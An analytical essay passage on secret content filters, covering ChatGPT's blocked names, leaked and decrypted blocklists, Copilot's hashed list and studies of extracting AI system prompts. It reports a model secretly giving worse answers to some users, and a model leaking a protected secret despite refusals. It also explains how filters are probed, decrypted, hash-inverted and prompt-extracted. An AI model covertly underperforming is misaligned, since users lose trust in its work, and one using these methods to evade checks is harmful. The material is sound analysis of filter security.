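In late November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed that it stopped with an error whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media tested other names and found that the same thing happened when "Jonathan Turley" or "Jonathan Zittrain", the names of two American law professors, appeared anywhere in a prompt. Within days, people on social media had listed six names, adding Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

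Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter (a fixed rule) on the model's output. The evidence is good. The error appeared every time, and the names caused no trouble for developers who used OpenAI's models outside ChatGPT, so the block had to be in the ChatGPT product, not the model. Asking the chatbot didn't help. In The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, ChatGPT replied that it could normally mention any name and wasn't sure what had happened.

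The reasons for the entries are less certain. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. But Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and nobody could explain why Faber's name was blocked. Ars Technica also tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and ChatGPT discussed him normally.

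Probing could identify which names triggered the error, but not why they were blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accused Ars Technica of falsely claiming to know the reason. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that the filter began with the Hood settlement and existed to prevent false statements about people. That plausibly explains how the filter began, but not why it included Zittrain or Faber.

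OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company had removed that block by early December. It would not discuss the other names, saying only that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Because OpenAI called only one entry a mistake, readers were left to conclude that the others were deliberate. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked ChatGPT who Jonathan Turley was and still got the error.

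A filter that shows an error every time it blocks a name is among the easiest to probe, because one message is enough to test each name. Even so, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the six names people found were most of the list or a small part of it. Several belonged to public figures who had complained about ChatGPT or written about it. If the list also contained a private person, that person might be the only one who ever found out.

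The block inconvenienced people who had nothing to do with any complaint. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. It also reported that the prompt engineer Riley Goodside had stopped a ChatGPT session by hiding the name in faint type in an image, so people could use a listed name to disrupt other users' sessions. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that such systems can make people disappear with little recourse. OpenAI never contacted him about the block.

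### Codes for developers

Companies that build products on another firm's model need to know why a request failed so that their software can respond sensibly. Vendors therefore document their refusals, and at least one has become more specific. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, described a code, "refusal", that came with no message. It also gave developers a long test string that nobody would type by accident and that always triggered a refusal, so that they could check their software without sending anything objectionable.

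By November 2026, Anthropic was also returning a category, such as "cyber", and a sentence of explanation. The newer page still separates three cases. A classifier that stops an answer produces the refusal code, sometimes after part of the answer has arrived. A request that fails the input or copyright checks produces an ordinary error. A refusal by the model itself arrives as normal text. Developers can therefore see which layer responded without having to infer it, as was necessary with the Chinese services. Apple's separate error messages similarly let Citizen Lab identify the keyword filter. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, also has different codes for a content filter, a guardrail policy and a classifier refusal.

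The categories are broad, and Anthropic warns that legitimate security and life sciences work can trigger them. It leaves the category and explanation blank if a refusal fits no named category, and in a June 2026 guide it told developers to treat a refusal without these details as generic. The messages don't show which words set off the classifier or how close the text came to the threshold.

The developer decides what to display, so a specific message from the vendor can easily reach the user as a vague one or not at all. Anthropic's refusals arrive as technically successful responses, so a developer who monitors only errors won't notice them.

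### Specific, generic or silent

Suppose the hobby forum blocks a post about a poker-faced goalkeeper because "poker" is on its list. The operator could name the word, say the post looked like gambling promotion, say only that it couldn't publish the post, or drop the post without telling anyone.

If the service names the blocked word, the football fan can fix the post at once, but so can a spammer, who no longer needs the 20 or so probes it would take to find the word in a 1,024-character post by repeated halving. Naming only the category is a better compromise. The fan can probably spot the problem and has something to appeal against, while a spammer advertising a casino already knows that the post is about gambling. If the message names one of four categories, the filter has five possible responses, including acceptance, which carry at most log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits, compared with one bit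 for a plain yes or no. The extra information could help somebody map the whole filter faster, but it does little for somebody trying to get one advert through.

A generic refusal message hides less than it seems to if the software also sends more specific information. DeepSeek's users saw a polite suggestion to talk about something else, but anyone who could read the traffic saw a content-filter code. This is the worst combination for an operator, because skilled probers learn which check responded while ordinary users learn nothing. An operator who wants a generic refusal has to make the codes, timing and partial output generic too.

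Operators can also give users specific information about blocks and still charge for blocked requests. Anthropic tells users of its Fable models that they can edit a blocked message and try again. But it bills some requests that it blocks before any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to blocks for biology, for distillation (using one model's answers to train another) and for the development of frontier language models. Anthropic says that its filters had the fewest false positives in these categories as of September 2026. That limits how many honest users are billed for wrongly blocked requests, but doesn't eliminate such charges. Another Anthropic help page, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, told users that the filter was aimed at weapons of mass destruction and sometimes blocked legitimate requests.

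A service reveals the least to probers when it restricts a request without saying so, and Anthropic tried a version of this in June 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic at first had Claude Fable 5 give worse answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models, without telling them. This is close to Swire's hidden camera, since neither probers nor anyone else can easily distinguish a degraded answer from an ordinary bad one. Critics argued that they could no longer trust the company's releases. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" misaligned. Anthropic quickly gave in and began openly switching such users to a less capable model.

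A service that filters silently also hides its mistakes from the people most likely to report them. OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that ChatGPT warned users about links to the Republican fundraising site WinRed but not about similar links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. Outsiders could catch the error because the warning appeared on screen. If ChatGPT had left out the WinRed links without saying so, someone would have had to compare its answers about both parties to notice the omission.

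## Lists taken from software and leaked files

An outsider who obtains the operator's own file doesn't have to guess words, interpret refusals, or leave thousands of odd messages in the operator's logs. Most of the complete lists that researchers have published come from filters that ran on the user's device.

### Chat apps that carried their own blocklists

QQ's blocklist, recovered in 2004, was the easiest to extract. Hackers searched the Chinese chat program's files for readable text and found the whole list, because it was not encrypted.

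TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype, encrypted its lists. Each copy of the program had one list built in and downloaded a newer one from the company's server. In *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*, Knockel, Crandall and Saia describe how they decrypted both. In the older versions, the built-in list had 108 words and the downloaded one had 442.

The researchers decrypted the list largely by experimenting on the program. They made it fetch its list from their own server, so they could give it any list they liked. They already knew that the real list contained a particular English swear word, and they found its encrypted line by removing half of the lines at a time, the same method used to find a blocked word in a post. They then fed the program altered lines and worked out from the words it blocked how it decrypted them.

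Later versions used AES, a standard cipher that nobody knows how to break in practice. This added little protection because the key was inside the program, and other researchers had published it in 2006 after finding it in an earlier version. The newest versions were harder to analyse because Skype's software resisted debuggers, the tools that pause a program so that somebody can inspect it. The researchers got around this by making the program run some of their own code. A second chat program, Sina UC, had no such defences. The researchers located its encryption routine, ran the program and read the key as the program used it.

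One version of TOM-Skype also downloaded a list of 158 words used for surveillance rather than blocking. When an incoming message contained one of them, the program reported the text to the company without telling the user. Most of the entries concerned demolitions in Beijing, where people had reportedly been forced from their homes. Probing could not have revealed this list, because the messages arrived as usual. The surveillance was a hidden camera in Swire's sense, but every user had a copy of the word list.

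The team went on downloading the lists every day. Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues report in *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China* that they collected 88 lists with 4,256 different keywords over 21 months. Only 138 of the keywords (3.2%) appeared in both programs. In September 2012 TOM added words about an island dispute with Japan, but encrypted them with a method that the current program no longer used, so the entries did nothing. TOM tried again the next day and made the same mistake, and the entries were still useless four months later. The encryption apparently hid the fault from TOM's staff, although the researchers noticed it.

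In May 2013 a Twitter user noticed text referring to blocking in the Chinese version of LINE, a chat app developed by a Japanese company, and obtained a list of 150 words from the company's servers. The Next Web's *Line prepares to monitor its 150 million users* reported that the filter was not yet active. LINE switched it on despite the leak. Hardy (2013), in *Asia Chats*, showed that if a user chose China as their country during installation, the app downloaded a list and refused to send any message containing a listed word. Hardy also published a way to turn the filter off, which is hard for an operator to prevent when the filter runs on the user's phone.

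The lists from video platforms were much larger. Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2015), in *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, extracted 17,547 keywords from YY, 9158, Sina Show and GuaGua. According to Lantern, the keywords came from 42 lists and overlapped very little between companies.

#### How the companies reacted

LINE kept its filter and improved it. An update in Citizen Lab's *Asia Chats* (2013) series described changes to the app's filtering and traffic encryption within weeks of Hardy's report. In September 2014, LINE added regular expressions to its list (Deibert 2014).

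The video platforms seem to have done little to stop researchers from reading their keyword lists. Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016) tracked changes to the lists for a year, and the Open Technology Fund reports a total of 19,464 keywords from YY, 9158 and Sina Show between February 2015 and October 2016. Researchers could still read the lists 14 months after presenting the first study at a public conference. Perhaps the companies cared more about satisfying regulators than about stopping determined users, and so saw little value in keeping the lists secret.

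The TOM-Skype evidence is harder to interpret. In April 2011 TOM cut the blocking list for two recent versions to a single keyword, days after the researchers had started downloading it and before they had published anything. Knockel and colleagues suggested only a possible link to human rights talks between China and the United States that week. Sina UC emptied most of its lists in September 2012, and Crandall and colleagues thought the company might have moved the work to its servers, where they couldn't see it. If so, nobody knows whether the research prompted the move. TOM's lists remained recoverable for years, and a University of New Mexico page includes a July 2014 list from TOM's Android app.

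### Copilot's 1,170 hashes

GitHub's Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, came with a blocklist of 1,170 hashes instead of readable words. A hash function turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. When a programmer typed a word, Copilot could hash it and check whether the result was on the list, without storing the blocked words themselves.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, worked out what many of the numbers stood for. NYU's *Banned* reports that the list was meant to keep offensive terms out of prompts and suggestions, but also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment.

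The hash function itself was very simple. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published the code. The function starts with a fixed number, *h*, and reads the word one character at a time. At each step it multiplies *h* by 33, combines the result with the character's numerical code *c*, and keeps only the last 32 binary digits:

*h* ← (33 × *h*) ⊕ *c* (mod 2³²)

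The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The word "copilot" comes out as e2ff5182 in hexadecimal (base-16) notation.

### What a dictionary does to a hash

An outsider can recover ordinary words without reversing the hash, by hashing every word in a dictionary and seeing which results are on the list. At a million hashes a second, a modest speed for a function this simple, a dictionary of 50,000 words takes a twentieth of a second. One pass checks the dictionary against all 1,170 entries.

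The outsider also has to worry about accidental matches. A 32-bit hash has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if it spreads texts evenly, the expected number of accidental matches for one entry is

number of candidates / 2³²

With the 50,000-word dictionary, the chance that a given entry matches some word by accident is about 0.00001. Across the whole list, the expected number of accidental matches is 0.014, so any word that matches is almost certainly the real entry.

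| Candidates | Number | Time at a million a second | Accidental matches per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in a dictionary | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds | 0.00001 |
| All strings of six letters | 309 million | 5 minutes | 0.07 |
| All two-word phrases from the dictionary | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes | 0.6 |
| All three-word phrases from the dictionary | 125 trillion | 4 years | 29,000 |
| All strings of 11 letters | 3,670 trillion | 116 years | 855,000 |

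The function had a weakness that made it much faster to search, so the last row is less safe than it looks. Dolan-Gavitt, under the username moyix, posted a program that tried every 11-letter string on a graphics processor. A commenter then reported doing the same search in about a minute on an ordinary processor, using a "meet in the middle" attack.

This kind of attack works because each step of the function can be undone. The outsider calculates forwards from the start for every possible first six letters, and backwards from the stored hash for every possible last five. When a forward and a backward calculation reach the same number, the two pieces join to form an 11-letter string that produces the stored hash. This takes about 321 million calculations, compared with 3,670 trillion for trying every 11-letter string.

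Even a fast search leaves about 855,000 different 11-letter strings that share each hash. Nearly all are gibberish, so somebody looking for a swear word or a political term can usually pick out the real one.

#### Better hashing

GitHub could have used a stronger, one-way function, whose steps nobody knows how to undo. This would have stopped the backwards calculation, but an outsider could still have hashed a dictionary with it. A longer hash would have removed accidental matches, making the outsider even more certain of each word found. A shorter hash would have created more doubt, but the filter would also have blocked more harmless words. With 1,170 entries and 32 bits, it wrongly blocks about one harmless word in 3.7 million, while with 20 bits it would block about one in 900.

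Operators can also slow the hash function down deliberately, as websites do when they store passwords. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, an outsider needs 83 minutes to hash a dictionary of 50,000 words, which is still not long, but a programmer who opens a file with 500 different words waits 50 seconds for the filter to check them. Hashing the dictionary takes the same amount of work as screening 100 such files, so an operator can't slow the outsider down without also slowing the filter.

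Another standard protection for passwords is a salt, a random value that the software mixes into each text before hashing it. Copilot's list had none. A salt prevents an outsider from using one precomputed table of hashes against many lists, but the device needs the salt to apply the filter, so the outsider can read it too. A different salt for each of the 1,170 entries would make the outsider hash the dictionary 1,170 times, but the filter would also have to hash every word the user types 1,170 times.

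Hashing protects passwords reasonably well because people can choose ones that aren't in any dictionary, but blocklist entries are easier to guess because they have to be things people actually write. Long phrases are harder to guess. TOM-Skype's list included exact sentences from protest instructions, which an outsider with only the hashes would have struggled to work out, but someone with a copy of the instructions could have checked every sentence in seconds.

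### A device that holds the list and the key

An outsider without the key can't recover an encrypted list by guessing words, but a filter that runs on the device has to decrypt its list before using it. Packt's textbook chapter *Encrypting Core ML models* describes the usual arrangement for machine learning models in iPhone apps. The app downloads a key, stores it securely on the phone, and uses it to load a decrypted copy of the model into memory. This protects the model from someone who steals only the encrypted file, but the phone's owner also has the key and the program that decrypts the file.

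Apple's technical paper *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) mentions "content filtering and locale-specific evaluation" among the safeguards for Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features for phones and computers. The rules themselves were in encrypted files on users' machines. A developer using the name BlueFalconHD obtained the key on a Mac, decrypted the files and published them on GitHub in the summer of 2025.

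According to *apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted*, SourcePulse's summary of the project, the files contain phrases to reject, phrases to remove and regular expressions, sorted by region and language. This familiar kind of blocklist accompanied some of the most advanced language software Apple had released. Apple does not appear to have commented publicly.

Readers began comparing the lists. In a forum discussion, *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, one of them noticed that the American list for suggested email replies blocked phrases such as "white people" and "illegal immigrant", and that the Danish list blocked the same phrases in Danish. The reader had expected terms that matter in Danish arguments about race, and concluded that Apple was mainly trying to avoid bad publicity in America. The two lists are weak evidence for that, since Apple may simply have started by translating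 the American one. Outsiders probing the Danish filter with Danish slurs would have had trouble discovering where the list came from.

A year earlier, some of Apple's AI instructions could be read without decryption. *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (Willison, 2024) described files that a Reddit user had found in a system folder, including a prompt that told a model to sort image requests into "Safe" or "Unsafe" and listed 12 unsafe categories. Willison predicted, but did not test, that people would find this filter easy to trick. The encrypted files of 2025 held a different kind of rule, so the earlier discovery may not be why Apple encrypted them.

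#### Learned classifiers on the device

Outsiders can also extract learned classifiers from a device. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 machine learning files from Apple's phones, tablets, computers and television boxes, and converted 155 unreadable bundles into a form that other software can load. The collection includes models for spam filtering and battery prediction. The researchers also found an internal build token and an internal storage path, which they reported to Apple.

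Someone who copies a classifier doesn't get a list of forbidden words, but they can privately test as many messages on it as they like. The limits on accounts and messages that protected WeChat's list don't apply to a model running on an outsider's own machine. On the researchers' test device, a classifier for text messages took at most 52 milliseconds per message, which is fast enough to test 1.6 million messages a day. Lowd and Meek's most demanding spam search would take seven years at 100 probes a day, but under four hours on a copy this fast.

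#### When the device can't see the answer

A list can be stored on a device in a form the device cannot read. In August 2021 Apple proposed to check users' photos for known images of child sexual abuse before the photos were uploaded to iCloud. As *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) explains, the part of the system on the phone worked with Apple's servers through cryptographic protocols. The phone could not determine by itself whether a photo had matched.

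This only works for a filter that reports to the operator. A filter that blocks a message on the spot has to reveal to the device that the message is forbidden, so the device's owner can test a dictionary on it. The arrangement also gives up the main attraction of filtering on the device, which is that nothing about the user's text is sent to the company. Another problem was that the public could not inspect what Apple was looking for. Apple suggested that a third party might verify the database, but had not said who.

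### Documents that got out

Lists also leak through employees and careless storage. Crandall and colleagues describe files leaked in 2009 by an employee of Baidu, China's leading search engine. The files contained lists of blocked words and web addresses, along with guidelines for deciding what else to censor. No one could have obtained those guidelines by taking software apart, because they were written for people to follow.

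The best-known Western case is Facebook's list of dangerous individuals and organisations, which The Intercept published in October 2021. It had more than 4,000 entries, including terrorist groups, militias, musicians and people who had been dead for decades. Facebook had declined its Oversight Board's recommendation to publish at least part of the list, arguing among other things that this would help banned groups get around its rules. That argument is weaker for the groups than for their sympathisers, because a terrorist organisation whose pages keep disappearing knows that Facebook has banned it, while an ordinary user might not know that praising a particular group is a violation. The list also contained only names, without the methods Facebook's software used to recognise posts about them, which somebody trying to get a post through would want to know.

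In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a dataset left on an unsecured server hosted by Baidu. It contained about 133,000 examples of text for a language model to check for sensitive subjects, such as corruption, labour disputes and Taiwan. It isn't clear who built it. A dataset like this strongly suggests what worries a censor, but it doesn't include the model's threshold or show how the model would classify a new sentence, so it is a poor substitute for the filter. Someone could train an imitation on the examples, but would then have to find out how often it agreed with the original.

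The largest leak, in September 2025, exposed more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells filtering equipment to governments, and from a research laboratory connected with it. It showed that Geedge had customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Kerckhoffs's advice applies here because Geedge can replace a list of blocked sites in an afternoon, but replacing the design of equipment already installed in several countries would take years.

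### Rules published on purpose

Some filters that face adversaries have had public rules from the start. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter that many mail servers use, publishes its tests and the points each one adds. By default it marks a message as spam at five points. The project argues that using many different tests makes it harder for a spammer to find one thing to work around. A site can also train part of the filter on its own mail, so a spammer who has read every published rule still doesn't know exactly how a particular server will score a message. This is quite close to Kerckhoffs's ideal of a public design with a private part that each site can change.

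The OWASP Core Rule Set, which screens requests to websites for attack code, is open so that when an online shop rejects a real customer, its administrator can find the rule responsible and adjust it. Public rules also make research possible, such as Argyros and colleagues' tests on web firewalls.

Ad blockers can't keep their rules secret, because the rules run in the user's browser, where advertisers can read them. EasyList, the main public list, depends on volunteers who report advertisements that it misses. Advertisers change their web addresses and pages to escape particular rules, and *Who Filters the Filters*, a 2018 study, classified the ways they did this. The volunteers add new rules in return. By the time of the study, EasyList alone was big enough to use up all the rules an iPhone allowed, leaving no room for the regional lists that people reading in other languages needed.

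Google publishes *blocked terms*, a small list for a check that programmers can run on their own code. It contains patterns such as `black.?list`, which matches "blacklist", "black-list" and "black list". Google loses nothing by publishing the list, because it wants programmers to read it and choose other words. A forum's spam filter, by contrast, is defeated when a spammer replaces "casino" with "club".

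Publication also lets outsiders spot mistakes easily, without sending any probes. The pronouns on Google's list have markers that restrict them to whole words, but "native" has none, so the pattern as written would also match "alternative".

### Evasion before and after disclosure

None of these cases includes a measurement of evasion before and after the rules became public. Researchers counted TOM-Skype's keywords daily but not the forbidden messages that got through. The same is true of LINE, the video platforms, Copilot and Apple Intelligence. Facebook could have compared posts about the listed groups before and after October 2021, but it has published no such comparison. The EasyList study examined evasion, but EasyList was already public, so there was no earlier period of secrecy to compare.

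The limited evidence suggests that many people evaded these filters without having the list. TOM-Skype's and Sina's lists contained dozens of ways of referring to 4 June 1989, including "May 35th", "March 96th" and "32x2". Users had invented these to get around censorship, and the companies had noticed and added them. Knockel and colleagues found copies of protest instructions circulating in July 2011 with dashes through the blocked phrases, or with the phrases reworded. The people who wrote these versions may have been avoiding some other filter, but they clearly knew roughly what to avoid.

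In a GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, programmers complained that the assistant stopped when their code dealt with gender. One of them worked in fashion, where gender is an ordinary database category. A reply promptly suggested disguising the word. Nobody needed the full blocklist to find a workaround, though seeing it would have helped them identify the cause sooner.

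These examples all involve people who could see that something was blocked or who knew that their subject was sensitive, so they don't show what disclosure would do when a rule has no visible effect. Disclosure probably helps evaders most with rules like that. Somebody discussing a demolition in Beijing on TOM-Skype had no reason to suspect that the address was on a surveillance list, and could have learned this by reading the list but not by trial and error.

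Knockel and colleagues proposed that keyword censorship works better when people don't know the keywords and believe that somebody is watching. If so, secrecy would help the censor by deterring cautious people from attempting evasion at all, rather than by making evaders try more times. They offered this as a conjecture for others to test, and their data couldn't settle it.

#### Which lists get out

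The lists that outsiders have read in full are not a fair sample of hidden lists. When Crandall and colleagues chose to study TOM-Skype and Sina UC, they knew of no other Chinese chat programs that filtered on the device. TOM-Skype could hardly filter anywhere else, because messages travelled directly between users, with no central server to check them. It had 2.1 million daily users, while QQ, then the market leader, had 190.3 million.

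This evidence mostly leaves out companies that kept their lists on a server, as well as those that protected a list on the device well enough to discourage everyone who tried to extract it. Leaks are also a biased sample, since they come from organisations with unhappy employees or badly secured servers. These cases alone would suggest that hidden lists nearly always get out, because the ones that stayed hidden can't be counted.

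The open rule sets have the opposite bias. SpamAssassin's developers could publish their rules because they had designed a filter that still works when its rules are public, and EasyList's maintainers had nothing to keep secret. Their success doesn't show that an operator who relies only on a short list of words could publish it just as safely.

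## System prompts as secret rules

A system prompt is much harder to keep secret than a blocklist, even when both sit on the operator's own server. The operator can expect the blocklist to stay there unless an employee leaks it or somebody breaks in. But the language model has to read the system prompt to follow it, and the same model writes the replies that users see.

A probe of the hobby forum's keyword filter reveals at most one bit of information, but a reply of several hundred words from the forum's assistant can contain a short system prompt in full. The assistant's model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one continuous text, and anything in that text can influence any word of the reply. Developers can train a model not to reveal its instructions, but training only makes disclosure less likely. An operator can also check replies for the prompt's exact wording, but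 a summary of the rules could pass this check because it would contain little of that wording.

A model can leak part of a secret even when it refuses to reveal it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models a number to protect, and all eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers still recovered two-digit numbers perfectly from two of the models, and four-digit numbers 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6, using only answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. They learned nothing useful from two other models about numbers of four digits or more. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy per digit rose from about 5% with a one-line instruction, no better than guessing, to 64% with a long confidentiality policy. A number is much simpler than a set of written rules, and the researchers had to know its length in advance,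 so the experiment is weak evidence of how much of a prompt would leak this way.

Other experiments in 2026 tried to recover the prompts themselves. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 commercial models and concluded that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that recovery gets worse as prompts become longer and more structured, and when users see only a processed final output. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), whose title states its main result, cites a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues. That study found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their own added instructions) were vulnerable to extraction.

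The conclusions of Zheng and Li conflict less than they seem to, because the two papers measured success differently. Zheng and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if repeated attempts produced similar answers, while Li and colleagues compared what they recovered with prompts they already had. An outsider can probably get the gist of most prompts, but the exact text of a long one is harder to recover. The forum's assistant has to answer in words, so little of its output can be hidden, and its prompt is less protected than that of an agent that only clicks buttons on a screen.

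### What 407 prompts contain

People often read leaked prompts as lists of what an AI company forbids. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) checked this against 407 prompts from 62 vendors, merged from four public collections. The prompts come from chatbots, coding tools and small assistants built into other products. Anthropic had published 31 of them itself, and users had extracted or reconstructed nearly all the others.

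A program split each prompt into blocks of about a paragraph and sorted each block into one of eight subjects by its vocabulary. The researchers checked six blocks from each subject to estimate how often the program was right.

| Subject | Share of words | Correct, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and procedures | 58.0% | 4 |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% | 4 |
| Memory and context | 7.4% | 5 |
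| Safety policy | 5.4% | 4 |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% | 5 |
| Legal matters and intellectual property | 2.1% | 6 |
| Handling of untrusted text | 0.2% | 5 |
| Other | 11.7% | 2 |

More than half of the words therefore concerned tools, such as how to run a search or edit a file. The researchers also found 4,725 lines with emphatic markers such as "CRITICAL" or "NEVER", of which 639 concerned the use of tools, 478 the safe editing of files and code, 121 copyright, and only 56 harmful content. Another 76 concerned protecting the assistant and its instructions, so vendors put more emphasis on secrecy than on harmful content.

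Some of the text was hardly secret, because several vendors used it. Half of the five-word sequences in the prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy also appeared in the prompt for Cline, another coding tool. The two prompts introduced the assistant with the same sentence, apart from the name. Copying on this scale was rare, though, and most vendors seem to have written their own text.

#### How far to trust the percentages

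Word count is a poor measure of importance. "Never discuss gambling sites" is four words long, but it could be the only instruction the forum's operator really cares about. Patsakis and colleagues likewise point out that a single sentence can be decisive.

The count of 56 lines also leaves out a lot of safety text. The researchers' nine subjects cover at most 2,434 of the 4,725 emphatic lines, so nearly half fit none of them. A separate count found 220 lines that combined refusal language with words about safety, so most instructions to refuse something dangerous evidently don't use capital letters.

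The program that sorted the blocks was right about 35 of the 48 in the sample, a precision of 73%. But the sample gave all eight subjects equal weight, and the program did worse than average on tools, which take up most of the words. Weighting each subject by its share of words lowers the precision to about 65%. Six blocks per subject are also too few to say much about any one subject. The true precision for safety policy could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The labels that the researchers treated as correct came from automatic scoring, not human readers.

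The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Even if a third of the tool text were mislabelled, as in the sample, and all of that third were about safety, tools would still take up about 39% of the words and safety about 25%.

The averages also mix very different products, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in evasion. In prompts for coding agents, more than 80% of the words concerned tools. The researchers judged that 152 of the 155 chatbot prompts emphasised caution or truth-seeking, and that none of the coding prompts did. People seeking forbidden answers usually ask a chatbot, so the 5% figure probably understates how much policy they would find in its prompt.

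### Official and leaked versions of the same prompt

Anthropic publishes prompts for its Claude apps, so Patsakis and colleagues could compare five of them with leaked prompts for the same models. They calculated the share of five-word sequences in each official prompt that also appeared verbatim in the leaked one.

| Model | Official, words | Leaked, words | Official text found in leaked file |
|---|---|---|---|
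| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |

This is a strict test, because changing one word breaks up to five sequences. If a fraction *r* of the words differ and the changes are scattered at random, the expected share of matching sequences is

(1 − *r*)⁵

A match of 94% then means that about 1% of the words differ, and a match of 76% means about 5%. Sonnet 4.6's match of 38% would mean that about 18% differ. Real changes tend to come in clumps, so the Sonnet 4.6 file might instead be missing whole sections or come from a different version of the prompt. Patsakis and colleagues treat this result as an outlier and don't explain it.

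The leaked files were five to eight times as long as the official ones. On average, safety policy made up 34.5% of the official text and 8.9% of the leaked text, while tools made up 17.1% of the official text and 57.2% of the leaked text. If the leaked files are accurate, someone who read only the published prompts would greatly overestimate the share of Claude's instructions that concerns safety.

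Although safety took up a smaller share of the leaked files, they had more safety text in total. Multiplying the average lengths by the average shares gives roughly 1,060 words on safety in an official prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. If that is right, the unpublished part contains some safety policy as well as descriptions of tools. The estimate is rough because it depends on the same program that got two of its six safety blocks wrong.

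The official prompts could still be accurate. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the page that introduces them, states that for current models the published text is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for other chats. A user who captured the prompt with web search and other tools turned on would get a longer text.

### Is a recovered prompt real?

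A model that is asked for its instructions may quote them, paraphrase them or make something up, and the user often can't tell which. Zheng and colleagues classed only 2% of the prompts they recovered as verbatim, 29% as detailed paraphrases and 68% as weak ones that gave little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless. Most chatbots could produce something like that without a system prompt.

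Asking repeatedly helps, but agreement between a model's answers shows only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong. In the same study, 11 of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong company as their developer. Six of them never named the right one, probably because their training data included text written by other companies' models.

It is also unclear whether every model in the study had a prompt to reveal. The researchers reached the models through a service for developers, and Anthropic's prompts for its apps don't apply to developers' requests, so a Claude model may have been describing its training. Agreement between attempts is better evidence when a prompt definitely exists. In tests with prompts the researchers wrote themselves, agreement and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.94.

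The best way to check a recovered prompt is to compare it with a copy from another source. The text recovered from xAI's Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the official prompt, and the text recovered for one part of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had taken from the installed software. These scores are cosines between vectors, like the ones ConceptDoppler used to compare terms, so 0.89 does not mean that 89% of the words match.

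A recovered prompt can also get a high similarity score when it is missing a single "not", which would give an evader the opposite of the real rule. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction that an agent should open the user's calendar and summarise coming events. They compared it with a version in which the agent must refuse to do these things, and with a correct paraphrase in a different format. The version with the opposite meaning scored higher than the correct one on four common measures, with scores of 84 and 27 out of 100 on one of them.

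#### What agreement can establish

A match with an official text is strong evidence that the matching part of a leaked file is genuine. No model could produce 94% of the five-word sequences in a 3,344-word document by chance. But the vendor had already published that part, and the match can't directly confirm the other 21,000 words in the leaked file. It does give more reason to trust them, because the file is accurate where people can check it.

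A supposed leak can also contain text that was already published. In July 2025, Willison discussed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's chatbot, had disclosed its system prompt. He noted that the model might have found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4 by searching the web, and that outsiders had no way to tell.

Independent captures are better evidence for unpublished text, but most prompts don't have any. Of the 407 files in the corpus, 341 had no near-duplicate in another collection. Even when two collections agree, both may have taken the text from the same user.

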